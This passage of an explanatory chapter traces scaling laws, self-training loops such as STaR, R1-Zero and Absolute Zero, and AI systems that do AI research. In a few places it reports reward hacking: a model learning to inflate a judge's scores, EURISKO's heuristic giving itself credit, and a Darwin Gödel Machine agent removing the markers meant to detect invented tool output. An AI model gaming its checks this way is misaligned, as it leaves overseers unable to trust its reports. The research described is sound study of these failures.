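Language models use what they have learned to make sense of new text, but each improvement in prediction takes more resources than the one before. By contrast, Lenat forecast that Cyc's growth would accelerate.

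The formula also does not predict which skills a model will have at a given loss. As models grew from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters, the loss fell smoothly, while accuracy on two-digit addition rose from about half to 100 per cent. The formula describes past experiments, so it may not hold for much larger models.

The early work recommended spending most additional compute on more parameters. In 2022, a DeepMind team led by Jordan Hoffmann found that the amount of training text mattered about as much. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) reports that DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 325 billion tokens of text. Its successor Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters (70 billion) and trained on about four times as many tokens (1.34 trillion). Chinchilla used nearly the same compute as Gopher and did better on most tests.

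### New forms of the size reply

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error, had already looked back on seventy years of AI research in a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that researchers had repeatedly built their own knowledge into programs and made some progress, but that two general methods, search and learning, then did better because they made better use of growing compute. He called the lesson bitter because researchers had wanted their own understanding to matter more.

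The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen went further in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), a response to GPT-3, arguing that the basic design for general intelligence may already be known. On this view, a network trained on hard and varied enough data first learns simple tricks. As it grows and runs out of tricks, the easiest way left to reduce the loss is to learn how things work, so general abilities appear without anyone designing them.

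Jeff Clune, a computer scientist then at Uber's AI laboratory, proposed a more ambitious plan in *AI-GAs* (2019), short for AI-generating algorithms. He doubted the usual plan of discovering the building blocks of intelligence one by one and then combining them, because there might be hundreds and nobody knew how to put them together. He wanted algorithms to search instead for network designs, learning procedures, and increasingly difficult training problems. Searching for problems would automate the graded lessons that Minsky had thought a general learner needed. Clune modeled his plan on evolution and accepted that the search might need enormous compute.

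Sutton, Gwern and Clune all say that something other than the program text must be large. GPT-3 is better evidence for Sutton's and Gwern's views than for Clune's, because people designed its network and its learning procedure. Nobody had to generate a course of training problems either, because existing text contained problems at every level of difficulty.

GPT-3 also supports komponisto's suggestion that an unintelligent process could organise the many parts of a mind. Training a network is such a process, and nobody had to list the parts.

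Lenat was right that a program would need an enormous amount of human knowledge but wrong about the form it would take. Cyc's staff had written assertions, while OpenAI collected text that people had already written for other reasons. OpenAI's staff still selected and prepared this text by filtering web pages for similarity to sources they considered good, removing near-duplicates, and giving books and Wikipedia extra weight.

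GPT-3 is not an example of bootstrapping, because it did not write, find or choose its training text and had no part in designing a successor. As with the compiler chain, people had already done the underlying work. In their acknowledgements, Brown and colleagues thank the "millions of people" whose writing they used. GPT-3's abilities were much more surprising than a compiler's, because nobody had written a program for answering trivia questions or using invented words.

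### Skill and the ability to acquire it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, argued that performance on tests may not show intelligence, because developers can make a system skilled at a task by giving it enough built-in knowledge or training examples. He proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. If one student learns a card game in ten rounds and another needs ten million, they may end up playing equally well, but the first is the better learner.

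By this standard, AlphaZero is poor at learning chess and GPT-3 is poor at learning English. Brown and colleagues listed this inefficiency among GPT-3's limitations. But after training on hundreds of billions of tokens, GPT-3 could learn to use the made-up word "screeg" from one definition and a few examples with other words. A defender can argue that the inefficient training produced an efficient learner, much as evolution produced children who learn quickly. Chollet's answer is to test systems on tasks where their earlier experience is little help.

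Chollet designed a set of coloured-grid puzzles, ARC, for this purpose. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a hidden rule, which the solver must apply to a new grid. GPT-3 could solve almost none of them. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5 per cent on one version, after training on some of the public puzzles and using a great deal of computing power on each new puzzle. The result weakens the claim that such systems can't handle unfamiliar problems, but it also illustrates Chollet's point that developers can raise a system's skill by adding resources such as training data, without making it better at learning new tasks.

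In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues introduced a broader test, which gave AI agents real freelance projects in areas such as architecture, data analysis and video animation. An agent succeeded if its work was at least as good as what a human professional had delivered. When the test was released that October, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 per cent.

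These agents differed from GPT-3 in much more than size. Brown and colleagues had expected pure text prediction to reach its limits and had suggested three additions, all of which developers later made: pictures, human judgments of what the model should aim for, and learning by trial and error.

A single model that does professional work in so many fields is not narrow in the way a checkers program is, but it still failed on most of the projects. The score doesn't settle Chollet's question either, because training may have included a great deal of similar work. A direct test would give a model and a person a job that is new to both, then count how many examples and corrections each needs. Bennett (2025), in *What The F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, predicts that models built by scaling will always struggle with such jobs, since a new situation is by definition one with few examples.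 Bennett accepts that scale will eventually work, but says that "eventually is doing all the work in that sentence". Scores on these projects, however, rose from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent in 13 months.

### Whether induction can lead to explanation

Erik Larson, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, made a more fundamental objection in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). He distinguishes three kinds of inference. Deduction draws conclusions that must be true if the premises are. Induction generalises from many examples. Abduction guesses an explanation, as when someone sees a wet street and assumes it rained, then notices that only one stretch is wet and suspects a burst pipe. Larson argued that ordinary understanding depends on abduction, while machine learning is induction. He also argued that nobody has a theory of how to program abduction and that success with narrow systems brings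 us no closer to one.

*The Prospect of AGI*, a blog post by a critic of the AI laboratories, uses a similar distinction to argue that current models can't teach themselves the more general kind of reasoning, because nobody can use induction to arrive at abduction. It adds that none of the more than 100 billion people who have lived has made their own brain more intelligent.

The argument confuses the process that builds a system with what the system can do. Evolution does not reason, yet it produced people who form explanations. Similarly, a training process that only generalises from examples can produce a model that forms explanations, if forming them helps to predict text in which people explain things. The comparison with human brains is also weak, because engineers routinely edit networks and test the result, which people have never been able to do with their own neurons.

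Larson's more careful claim has held up better. The scaling laws predict how much the loss will fall, but they do not explain why a model with lower loss should be able to explain a burst pipe. Larson was right that no such theory existed, but he also expected progress to require one, and engineers found a working method without it.

### A critic who says these systems are not general

Roitblat accepts that current models do useful work but denies that they are on the way to general intelligence. People choose the problem, the training data, the number of layers, the training task, the measure of success and the prompt, so in Roitblat's view the machine only adjusts its parameters. Roitblat calls this dependence on people "anthropogenic debt" and cites a medical study that compared a language model with doctors. The model did well, but the researchers had spent considerable time refining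 its prompt, so Roitblat credits them.

The list accurately describes how people build models, but it doesn't show that the finished models are narrow. A student also depends on other people for language, textbooks and exam questions. The phrase "adjusting parameters" understates a process that sets 175 billion numbers, none of which any person chose. The prompt also matters less than it did. In the Remote Labor Index, an agent works from a project brief and files, as a human freelancer would.

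Roitblat also argues that passing a test can't show how a system passed it. A model might use a general method or one that works only on that test. This argument is a good reason to distrust any single score, including 41.3 per cent, but it weakens as the tasks become more varied, because a model is less likely to have a separate trick for each one.

One of Roitblat's predictions was easier to check. He thought that when a problem requires a new way of looking at it, models could only report an insight that people had already published, and would not be able to solve the problem if nobody knew the answer. His example asks whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares of a chessboard with two opposite corners missing. Trying arrangements one by one takes a very long time. But each domino covers one dark and one light square, and the missing corners are the same colour, so it can't be done.

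In December 2026, *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, a post on the mathematics blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, reported that an Anthropic model had settled a question mathematicians had worked on for decades. The question is whether every transformation of a certain kind, acting on an infinite-dimensional space, maps some smaller part of that space into itself. The model constructed a transformation that does not, and computer proof checkers accepted a formal version of the argument.

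## 2022 to 2026: Models that train on their own output

GPT-3 learned from text it had no part in producing. Since 2022, researchers have tested whether a trained model can keep improving by writing its own training material. The model generates answers to many questions, an automatic check picks out the good ones, training makes similar answers more likely, and the process repeats. Each round starts from the ability gained in the previous one, as a bootstrapping method requires.

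Researchers disagree about when training a model on its own output counts as self-improvement. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for any loop that runs without continuous human supervision, even if it relies on a teacher model or an outside verifier. A stricter definition allows the model only a list of questions. Most successes so far meet only the looser definition.

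### Ten worked examples

Language models often do better on a problem if they write out their reasoning before they answer. Teaching them this by example is expensive, because somebody has to write the reasoning. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, had the model write it instead. They took GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, and gave it ten common-sense questions with reasoning and answers, plus 9,741 multiple-choice questions with answers only. One question asks where you put your grapes just before checking out (in a grocery cart). The loop had four steps:

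1. GPT-J reads the ten examples, then writes reasoning and an answer for every question.
2. A program throws away all reasoning that led to a wrong answer.
3. The researchers train the original GPT-J on the reasoning that is left.
4. The newly trained model goes back to step 1.

In a separate experiment on addition, the model made little progress on sums of a given length until it was good at sums one digit shorter. Minsky had thought a general learner would need to work through problems in order of difficulty like this. Nobody had to set the order here, because the check let through only sums the model could already do.

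The loop stalls once the model stops solving new questions, since failed answers contribute nothing to training. Zelikman and colleagues addressed this by giving the model the correct answer to each question it had missed, asking it for reasoning that led to that answer, and deleting the hint before training. With hints, accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1 per cent to 32 per cent in one round. On the common-sense questions, GPT-J's accuracy rose from 36.6 to 72.5 per cent, almost equal to that of a version of GPT-3 that was 30 times larger and trained on the same questions. On word problems from school mathematics, accuracy rose only from 3.1 to 10.7 per cent.

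People had supplied the questions, the answers and the ten examples. The starting model also had to do better than chance for the first round to work, and GPT-2 failed to do so even on addition. A correct answer doesn't prove that the reasoning was sound, since a guess among five options is right 20 per cent of the time. When the researchers sampled more varied attempts, more bad reasoning got past the check, and the model's written working for sums became nonsense.

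### From known answers to invented problems

STaR learned only from successes. Reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, also uses failures. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model called R1-Zero that learned to reason this way without a single human-written example of reasoning. R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each question. Simple rules gave every attempt a reward *r*, mainly for a correct final answer, and the training program then calculated its advantage:

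*A* = (*r* − mean reward of the 16) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards).

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a correct attempt earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If four of the 16 attempts are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success influences training more than a common one.

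R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school pupils, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, well above the average competitor's. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7 per cent. The model also began to reason at much greater length, go back over earlier steps and try other approaches, without being shown how.

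The outside help consisted of a large pre-trained model, the questions, the correct answers to mathematical problems, and tests for computer programs. DeepSeek did not use a second neural network to judge the reasoning because it had found that a model in training learns to exploit such a judge. A similar problem had occurred in EURISKO, where heuristic H59 assigned itself credit for other discoveries.

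*Absolute Zero* (2025) removed the human-written questions too. Its model writes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to get the output. This gives three kinds of problem. Take a program that adds the squares of two numbers and turns 3 and 4 into 25:

- Given the program and the input, predict the output.
- Given the program and the output, find an input that works. Here 0 and 5 would also be correct.
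- Given several inputs and outputs, write the program.

The computer rejects proposed programs that don't run, aren't safe or give different results each time. A similar system, R-Zero, splits the work between two copies of one model, with one learning to set problems at the limit of what the other can solve.

The "zero data" in *Absolute Zero*'s subtitle is true only of the problems, because the model had already learned from a huge amount of human text. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, compared one of the released models with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model from the same family that developers had trained to follow instructions. The two did about equally well on a standard set of competition problems (74.4 and 73.5 per cent), but the *Absolute Zero* model did worse on the hardest such problems (32.8 against 49.7 per cent)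 and on logic puzzles (5.1 against 18.1 per cent). The comparison is not controlled, because the models had different starting points, but practice on invented programs clearly did not fully replace what people had taught the other model.

### Reliable ability and new ability

A higher score can mean that a model has learned to do something new or that it now does reliably what it used to do occasionally. Researchers try to separate the two by giving it many attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* each time, the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds is

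pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

A model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time has about a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (1 − 0.99<sup>256</sup>). Training that raises its success rate to 80 per cent would make it far more useful, but the model could already solve the problem. It would be better evidence of new ability if, after training, the model could solve a problem that it had failed to solve in hundreds of attempts before.

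Training can raise a model's average success rate on a single attempt while lowering its average pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 1 per cent of the time, and training raises the first rate to 80 per cent but lowers the second to zero. The single-attempt average rises from 1 to 40 per cent, while the average pass@256 falls from 92 to 50 per cent.

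*Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (Strozzi, 2026) describes earlier work by Yang Yue and colleagues, who found that models trained by reinforcement learning beat their starting models when each had one attempt, but lost to them when each had many attempts.

Part of the reason is the formula for the advantage. If all 16 attempts at a question fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) lists this as one of the method's two basic limitations. With a success rate of 1 per cent per attempt, all 16 attempts fail 85 per cent of the time, and with a rate of one in a million they nearly always fail. The training signal is therefore weakest on problems the model rarely solves, which are the ones where new ability would show.

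Models may still gain new abilities this way, because practice on one problem can make another easier. In STaR's addition experiment, the model learned to solve longer sums after it had mastered shorter ones.

Pass@*k* can also count lucky guesses as successes. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23 per cent of the time. A high score over many attempts may therefore exaggerate what the starting model could do. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) note in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that studies examining the reasoning as well as the answer have reached more favourable conclusions about reinforcement learning.

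### When the untrained model catches up

Strozzi designed a test in which lucky guesses are rare and the model gets no help from a larger one. The tasks use a small programming language for editing text. Software writes a random program and runs it on made-up names, dates and email addresses. The model sees two examples of the program's input and output, but not the program, and has to write one that does the same thing. A solution counts only if it also works on ten unseen examples. Such tasks are easy to create and to check exactly, but hard to solve.

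Strozzi trained a 4-billion-parameter model for two rounds on its own successful programs, as in STaR. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved at least once.

| | Easy tasks, 8 attempts | Easy tasks, 64 attempts | Hard tasks, 8 attempts | Hard tasks, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-training | 46.0 | 68.0 | 38.0 | 57.5 |
| After two rounds | 53.0 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 52.5 |

The trained model does better than the earlier model with eight attempts but worse with 64. Strozzi repeated the training four times and got the same result at 64 attempts each time, on both sets of tasks. The training had made solutions that were already likely even more likely, and the model stopped finding some that it used to find occasionally.

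The gains also shrank. Averaged over the four runs, they fell from 7.2 percentage points in the first round to 1.9 in the second on the easy tasks, and from 5.1 to 2.8 on the hard tasks. If the system were getting better at improving itself, the gains should have grown, unless the remaining problems were getting harder just as fast.

Two rounds with one small model aren't conclusive, and Strozzi doesn't claim they are. The model only imitated its successes, and nothing in the training encouraged it to explore. Strozzi accepts that a noisier check, a teacher or a different training method might have changed the result.

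### Longer training, and twenty lessons at a time

The main counterevidence Strozzi discusses is ProRL, a 2025 study by Mingjie Liu and colleagues. They continued reinforcement learning for thousands of steps on a wide range of tasks, while limiting how far the model could drift from a reference copy they periodically updated. Success rates rose no matter how many attempts the model was allowed per problem. The trained model also solved some problems that the starting model never had, including graph-colouring puzzles larger than any it had trained on.

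Strozzi warns that "never" may only mean that nobody tried often enough. Some kinds of task in the text-editing experiment had no successes in three to five trials, but in larger samples the same kinds succeeded 5 to 38 per cent of the time. That is a good reason to distrust individual results of zero, but it doesn't explain why ProRL's model did better at every number of attempts, while Strozzi's fell behind at 64 attempts.

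Cai and colleagues tried to produce new ability deliberately. They ran each of five models 256 times on every training problem to find those at the edge of its ability. For each model, they chose ten problems that it rarely solved and ten that it never solved. They trained it briefly on a teacher's solutions to those twenty, and then trained it with reinforcement learning. They went through the whole procedure three times.

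On three sets of mathematics problems, the new method raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by an average of 0.5. But the effect of ordinary reinforcement learning varied widely. It cut the Llama model's pass@256 on one set from 73.6 to 55.4 per cent, but raised the Qwen3 model's on another from 12.2 to 36.7, which was more than the new method achieved there. So even without a teacher, whether training broadens or narrows a model's abilities seems to depend on the model.

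Before training, the five models together had 538 failures, cases in which a model could not solve a test problem in 256 attempts. After training, 226 of these became successes. Chance accounts for some of them, because a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts will still fail 256 times in a row about 60 per cent of the time. But chance should turn about as many successes into failures, and only 38 problems changed in that direction, so most of the gain looks real. This is good evidence that training can extend what a model can do, although a teacher had to supply the missing step, which took surprisingly few lessons.

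### A model that marks its own work

Qi and colleagues removed the outside check that all these systems relied on. They gave Google's Gemma 3 models puzzles without solutions. The puzzles were about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. If Ann says "Bob and I are both knaves", she can't be a knight, so she is lying, and Bob must be a knight. Each model wrote several answers to a puzzle and judged each answer several times. The researchers labelled an answer right or wrong if enough of its verdicts agreed, and discarded it otherwise. Training then made the answers judged right more likely than those judged wrong.

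The version with 4 billion parameters began at 31.0 per cent. One round of self-judged training raised it to 40.7, three rounds to 44.1, and starting with easier puzzles to 44.8. With answers judged against the true solutions (oracle supervision), the best result was 53.3. The self-judged results fall short of this by roughly 8 to 13 percentage points, the gap that Qi and colleagues report for most settings. Because it compares every self-judged method with the best oracle result, this gap is wider than some like-for-like gaps, such as the difference of about 6 points after one round of each.

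True solutions mattered most at the end of training. When the model judged its own answers to easy puzzles and then trained on harder ones with true solutions, it reached 53.3 per cent, the same as when it had true solutions throughout.

The exception to the gap was a larger model. In another version of the experiment, the model criticised its wrong answers and revised them, and training used the cases in which it judged that a revision had fixed the mistake. The results, in per cent, depended strongly on size:

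| Model size | Before training | Trained on its own judgments and revisions | Trained with true solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 7.8 | 7.8 | 12.5 |
| 4 billion | 31.0 | 42.2 | 46.6 |
| 12 billion | 47.5 | 52.8 | 53.6 |

The smallest model often changed right answers to wrong ones and did not improve, while the largest almost matched the results of training with true solutions. Like GPT-2's failure in STaR, this supports a version of the size reply in which the seed needs enough learned parameters before it can improve itself. But the necessary size varies. Qi and colleagues cite other experiments in which models with only 1.5 or 3 billion parameters improved.

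A model can learn from its own judgments because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. In these puzzles, it only has to check whether an answer is consistent with the statements. But training on its own judgments barely changed how many puzzles the model could solve at least once in 32 attempts, so it had mostly become more reliable on puzzles it could already solve.

### Why imitation alone goes nowhere

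The prospects are worse when nothing checks the output. A model that imitated its predecessor perfectly would be a copy of it, and real training is never perfect. Models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models can lose variety or accuracy, which is called model collapse.

Zenil and colleagues give a simple version. Suppose each generation learns only from *N* samples of the previous one's output and reproduces the frequencies it finds there. Measure diversity as the chance that two random samples differ. On average,

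diversity of the next generation = (1 − 1/*N*) × diversity of this one.

With 1,000 samples per generation, about 37 per cent of the original diversity is left after 1,000 generations. Rare items disappear first. A word that makes up one-thousandth of the output has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing in the next 1,000 samples, and once lost it can't come back.

Experiments on training neural networks with model-written data have had mixed results. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) cites a result in which even a tiny share of such data stopped larger training sets from helping. Zenil and colleagues cite others in which keeping the original data alongside the new data prevented the damage. These findings are compatible because replacing human text is a different procedure from adding to it.

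A modest share of outside data can be enough to correct the original error if that share doesn't fall too quickly. In another of their models, each generation mixes some outside data with its predecessor's output. If the outside share falls from 1/2 to 1/3 to 1/4 and so on, the original error shrinks toward zero. If it falls from 1/4 to 1/9 to 1/16 and so on, half of the original error remains forever.

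Zenil and colleagues first posted their argument in January 2026 and have since narrowed it. They now argue that a loop can't be relied on to improve without some signal of correctness from outside the model. If the same model proposes the changes, sets the target and judges the result, a rising score may show only that its outputs are more consistent with its own judgments.

The knights-and-knaves results fit the argument that closed loops can sometimes work but cannot be relied on. One model improved without outside help, but the smallest model made no progress under the same procedure. A model's own judgments are not a dependable way to determine whether it is improving.

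### Checks that do not come from the model

The usual reply is that a loop without people isn't necessarily closed, and Zenil and colleagues agree. A proof checker rejects invalid proofs, and a test suite rejects programs that fail it, however confident the model is. Where output can be checked this way, almost all the training data can come from the model, as it did with AlphaZero. An experiment can also add information about the world that was in neither the model nor the software. A proof checker is a fixed program, so a loop consisting only of a model and a proof checker is still subject to the logarithmic bound on complexity, although it can keep finding new theorems.

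Chen and colleagues rank checks by how trustworthy they are. Proof checkers come first, followed by tests that run a program, models trained to judge quality, and a model's confidence in its own answers. In the papers they surveyed, self-improvement was stronger with checks that ranked higher.

Reliably checking a model's answers does not guarantee stable training. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which a model learned to write code and the computer tested every answer. The model's success rate rose and then collapsed during the same run, sometimes almost to zero. Standard methods for keeping a model close to its earlier state did not prevent the collapse.

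### Where no good check exists

Essays and open-ended questions have no answer key, and R1-Zero was much weaker at them than at mathematics. For the finished R1, DeepSeek added thousands of examples of conversational reasoning. It also trained a model to judge helpfulness, using 66,000 pairs of answers that an earlier DeepSeek model had compared. DeepSeek used such judges in only the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because with longer use the model being trained learned to raise its scores from the judge without improving its answers.

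Having a model judge its own answers runs into the same problem. When Qi and colleagues moved from logic puzzles to a broad set of questions that included proofs and science, the 4-billion-parameter model gained only 1.6 points on a standard mathematics test and lost 0.2 on an easier one. They suspect that the model could not tell sound arguments from plausible but flawed ones.

Robotics and much of science have real checks, but each one may require equipment and a long wait. A program can test thousands of pieces of code in the time it takes to grow one cell culture. Zenil and colleagues point out that research in an unfamiliar area is harder still, because somebody must first decide what to measure, which instruments to build and which experiment would distinguish two explanations.

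Chen and colleagues identify the choice of research direction as the point where AI systems still depend most on people. Choosing a direction is difficult partly because nobody can quickly check whether it was a good one, and partly because it requires first deciding what is worth testing. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its axioms, but it cannot determine whether the theorem was worth proving.

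## 2023 to 2026: AI systems that do AI research

A model that trains on its own answers changes only its parameters. People still write the training code, choose the method and decide what to try next. Samuel did this job for his checkers program when he worked out why Alpha was learning erratically and changed its learning rules. Since 2023, researchers have been giving parts of the job to AI systems.

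Lenat hoped for something similar from EURISKO, but its edits to its own control program always introduced bugs. A modern language model has learned from an enormous amount of code and can usually make a change that runs. If it can also improve the methods that produce language models, each generation could help build a better one.

### Programs that rewrite programs

Eric Zelikman, who had led the work on STaR, made an early attempt in 2023. Zelikman and colleagues wrote an "improver", a program of a few dozen lines that prompts a language model for better versions of a program and keeps whichever scores highest. They then ran the improver on its own code. Later improvers did better on average than the original when GPT-4 made the suggestions, but worse with the weaker GPT-3.5. The program was tiny in both cases, so the difference came from the model.

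The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jeff Clune and colleagues presented in 2025, applied the idea to a whole coding agent, a language model that can run commands and edit files by itself. The model's parameters stay fixed. The system changes only the harness, the ordinary code around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks an agent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
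2. That agent rewrites its own harness to fix a weakness that showed up in tasks it failed.
3. The new agent attempts real programming problems, and automatic tests show which ones it has solved.
4. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of a sample of problems from SWE-bench, a collection of bug reports from real software projects, up from 20 per cent for the first agent. The system's changes to itself included better editing tools and a step that tries several solutions and chooses between them.

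To test whether the improvement was recursive, the researchers also ran a version in which the original agent made every change, so no improvement carried over to the improver. Its best score was 39 per cent, 11 points below the full system's. This difference is some of the best evidence that a system can get better at improving itself. But coding is a special case, because an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at rewriting its own code. An agent that got better at translation could not use that skill to improve its own harness.

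EURISKO's problem with cheating came back too. The researchers asked the system to stop agents from inventing the output of tools they had never run. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect invented output.

AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system from the same year, improves other programs rather than its own. A user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores the results. Google's Gemini models propose edits, AlphaEvolve runs each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for more edits. The system found faster code for a calculation used in training Gemini, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent.

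So Gemini had helped to train its own successors, but the loop was very weak. Suppose a 1 per cent saving led in turn to a further gain one-hundredth as large, and so on. By the formula Turing used for ideas, the total would be

1% × 1/(1 − 0.01) ≈ 1.01%.

Growth without limit would require each gain to lead to another at least as large. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, lists AlphaEvolve's faster code among the anecdotes suggesting that AI can speed up AI research. METR also warns that people mostly report the successes, which makes such examples hard to generalise from.

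According to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch agent worked on its own for about two days to improve the training code for a small language model. It tried roughly 700 changes and found about 20 that worked together, or one in 35. These cut the time needed to reach the performance of GPT-2 by around 11 per cent. Karpathy had already tuned the code without finding these changes, so the agent was doing more than repeating his work.

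A language model can also rewrite its own instructions. *Recursa* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues at the Chinese company Alibaba, 2026) describes a system that does this without help from a stronger model. The system first reads a collection of documents and sets itself practice tasks about them. It then attempts training tasks, diagnoses its failures and edits its written instructions and skills. It keeps only edits that fix some failures without breaking tasks that worked before. On unseen questions from a legal benchmark, the share of tasks on which the system met every requirement rose from 30 to 55 per cent with one model and from 35 to 46 per cent with another.

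| System | What it may change | What scores a change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own harness | Programming problems with automatic tests | The language model, the tests and the rule for choosing parents |
| AlphaEvolve | Marked parts of a program that somebody supplies | A function that somebody writes | The language models and the search procedure |
| Autoresearch | Training code for a small model | The small model's performance | The goal and the way of measuring it |
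| Recursa | Its instructions, skills and memory | Feedback on training tasks | The language model and the harness |

Chen and colleagues call this kind of work bounded self-refinement, because a fixed standard outside the system determines what counts as better. In open-ended self-improvement, the system could also revise the standard. They also mention "scientific amnesia", in which a system gets better results from one research campaign to the next but accumulates no knowledge of how to do research. Recursa tries to avoid this by storing notes on its attempts to improve and consulting them the next time. Its rising scores show that it got better at the legal tasks, but not that the notes helped it learn faster.

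### If one model edited another

In all four systems, the language model that does the work stays the same. A strong model could instead edit the parameters of a smaller one directly. Suppose this raised the smaller model's score on 500 mathematics problems from 10 to 50 per cent, a gain of 200 problems.

That result could mean that one AI had taught mathematics to another, or only that the edits had made the smaller model more reliable at solutions it could already find occasionally, as with the self-training in Strozzi's experiment. To tell the difference, researchers would have to give the unedited model many attempts at each problem.

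The result also would not show that the strong model could do as much for itself. To do so, it would have to find abilities in its own parameters that its developers had missed.

### What Anthropic measured

Most work on the strongest models happens inside a few companies, and outsiders know mainly what those companies choose to publish. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 2026, reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its codebase in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a similar share at OpenAI in April, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*.

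Anthropic's engineers were also adding eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because line counts measure quantity and not quality. In its March survey of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that AI let them produce about four times as much, which Anthropic suspects is also too high.

Anthropic runs a better-controlled test on each new model. The model receives code that trains a small AI system and has to make the code run as fast as possible without failing any correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The starting code left a lot of room for improvement, so these results are no reason to expect real training to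 become 52 times faster, but the comparisons between models and with people are fair.

Anthropic also gave agents an open research problem, how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. It measured success as

share of the gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor),

where the floor is the weak supervisor's own performance and the ceiling is what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct answers. If the floor were 60 per cent and the ceiling 80, a result of 70 would recover half the gap. Two researchers recovered about 23 per cent in a week. The agents recovered 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

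Chen and colleagues consider choosing a direction the hardest part of research to automate. To test how well models do this, Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn. It showed models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared each answer with the researcher's choice. It preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for the best model five months earlier.

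The selection matters a great deal here, because the researcher had made a poor choice in every one of these cases. In a separate set of 127 moments at which the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. If a fraction *s* of all research decisions were of the first kind, the model would win

0.64*s* + 0.20(1 − *s*)

of the time. That exceeds one half only if *s* is above 0.68, so the model would be the better guide overall only if researchers went wrong in more than two-thirds of their decisions. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is real progress, but the headline figure gives a misleading idea of how close models are to directing research.

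In September Anthropic published a broader index that rates each kind of research work from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement). As Raj reports in *AI is now building AI*, Claude was at level 4 for 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. At that level, AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above, where AI does large pieces under close direction, and none was at level 5. About 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

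### What OpenAI measured

In 2026, OpenAI published two reports titled *Research acceleration*. In the first, published in September, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour workdays of work for each workday of human labour. But high-level planning made up only a tiny part of their output, and people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

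OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, from November, estimates how often agents finish research tasks on their own:

| Kind of task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

If success on each task were independent of the others, an agent with the March rate would complete five two-to-four-hour tasks in a row about once in 1,600 attempts, and one with the October rate about once in 50. Doubling the success rate on single tasks therefore makes success on a five-task project about 32 times as likely. At the October rate, the agent would still fail at about 49 projects out of 50, and somebody would have to notice the failures.

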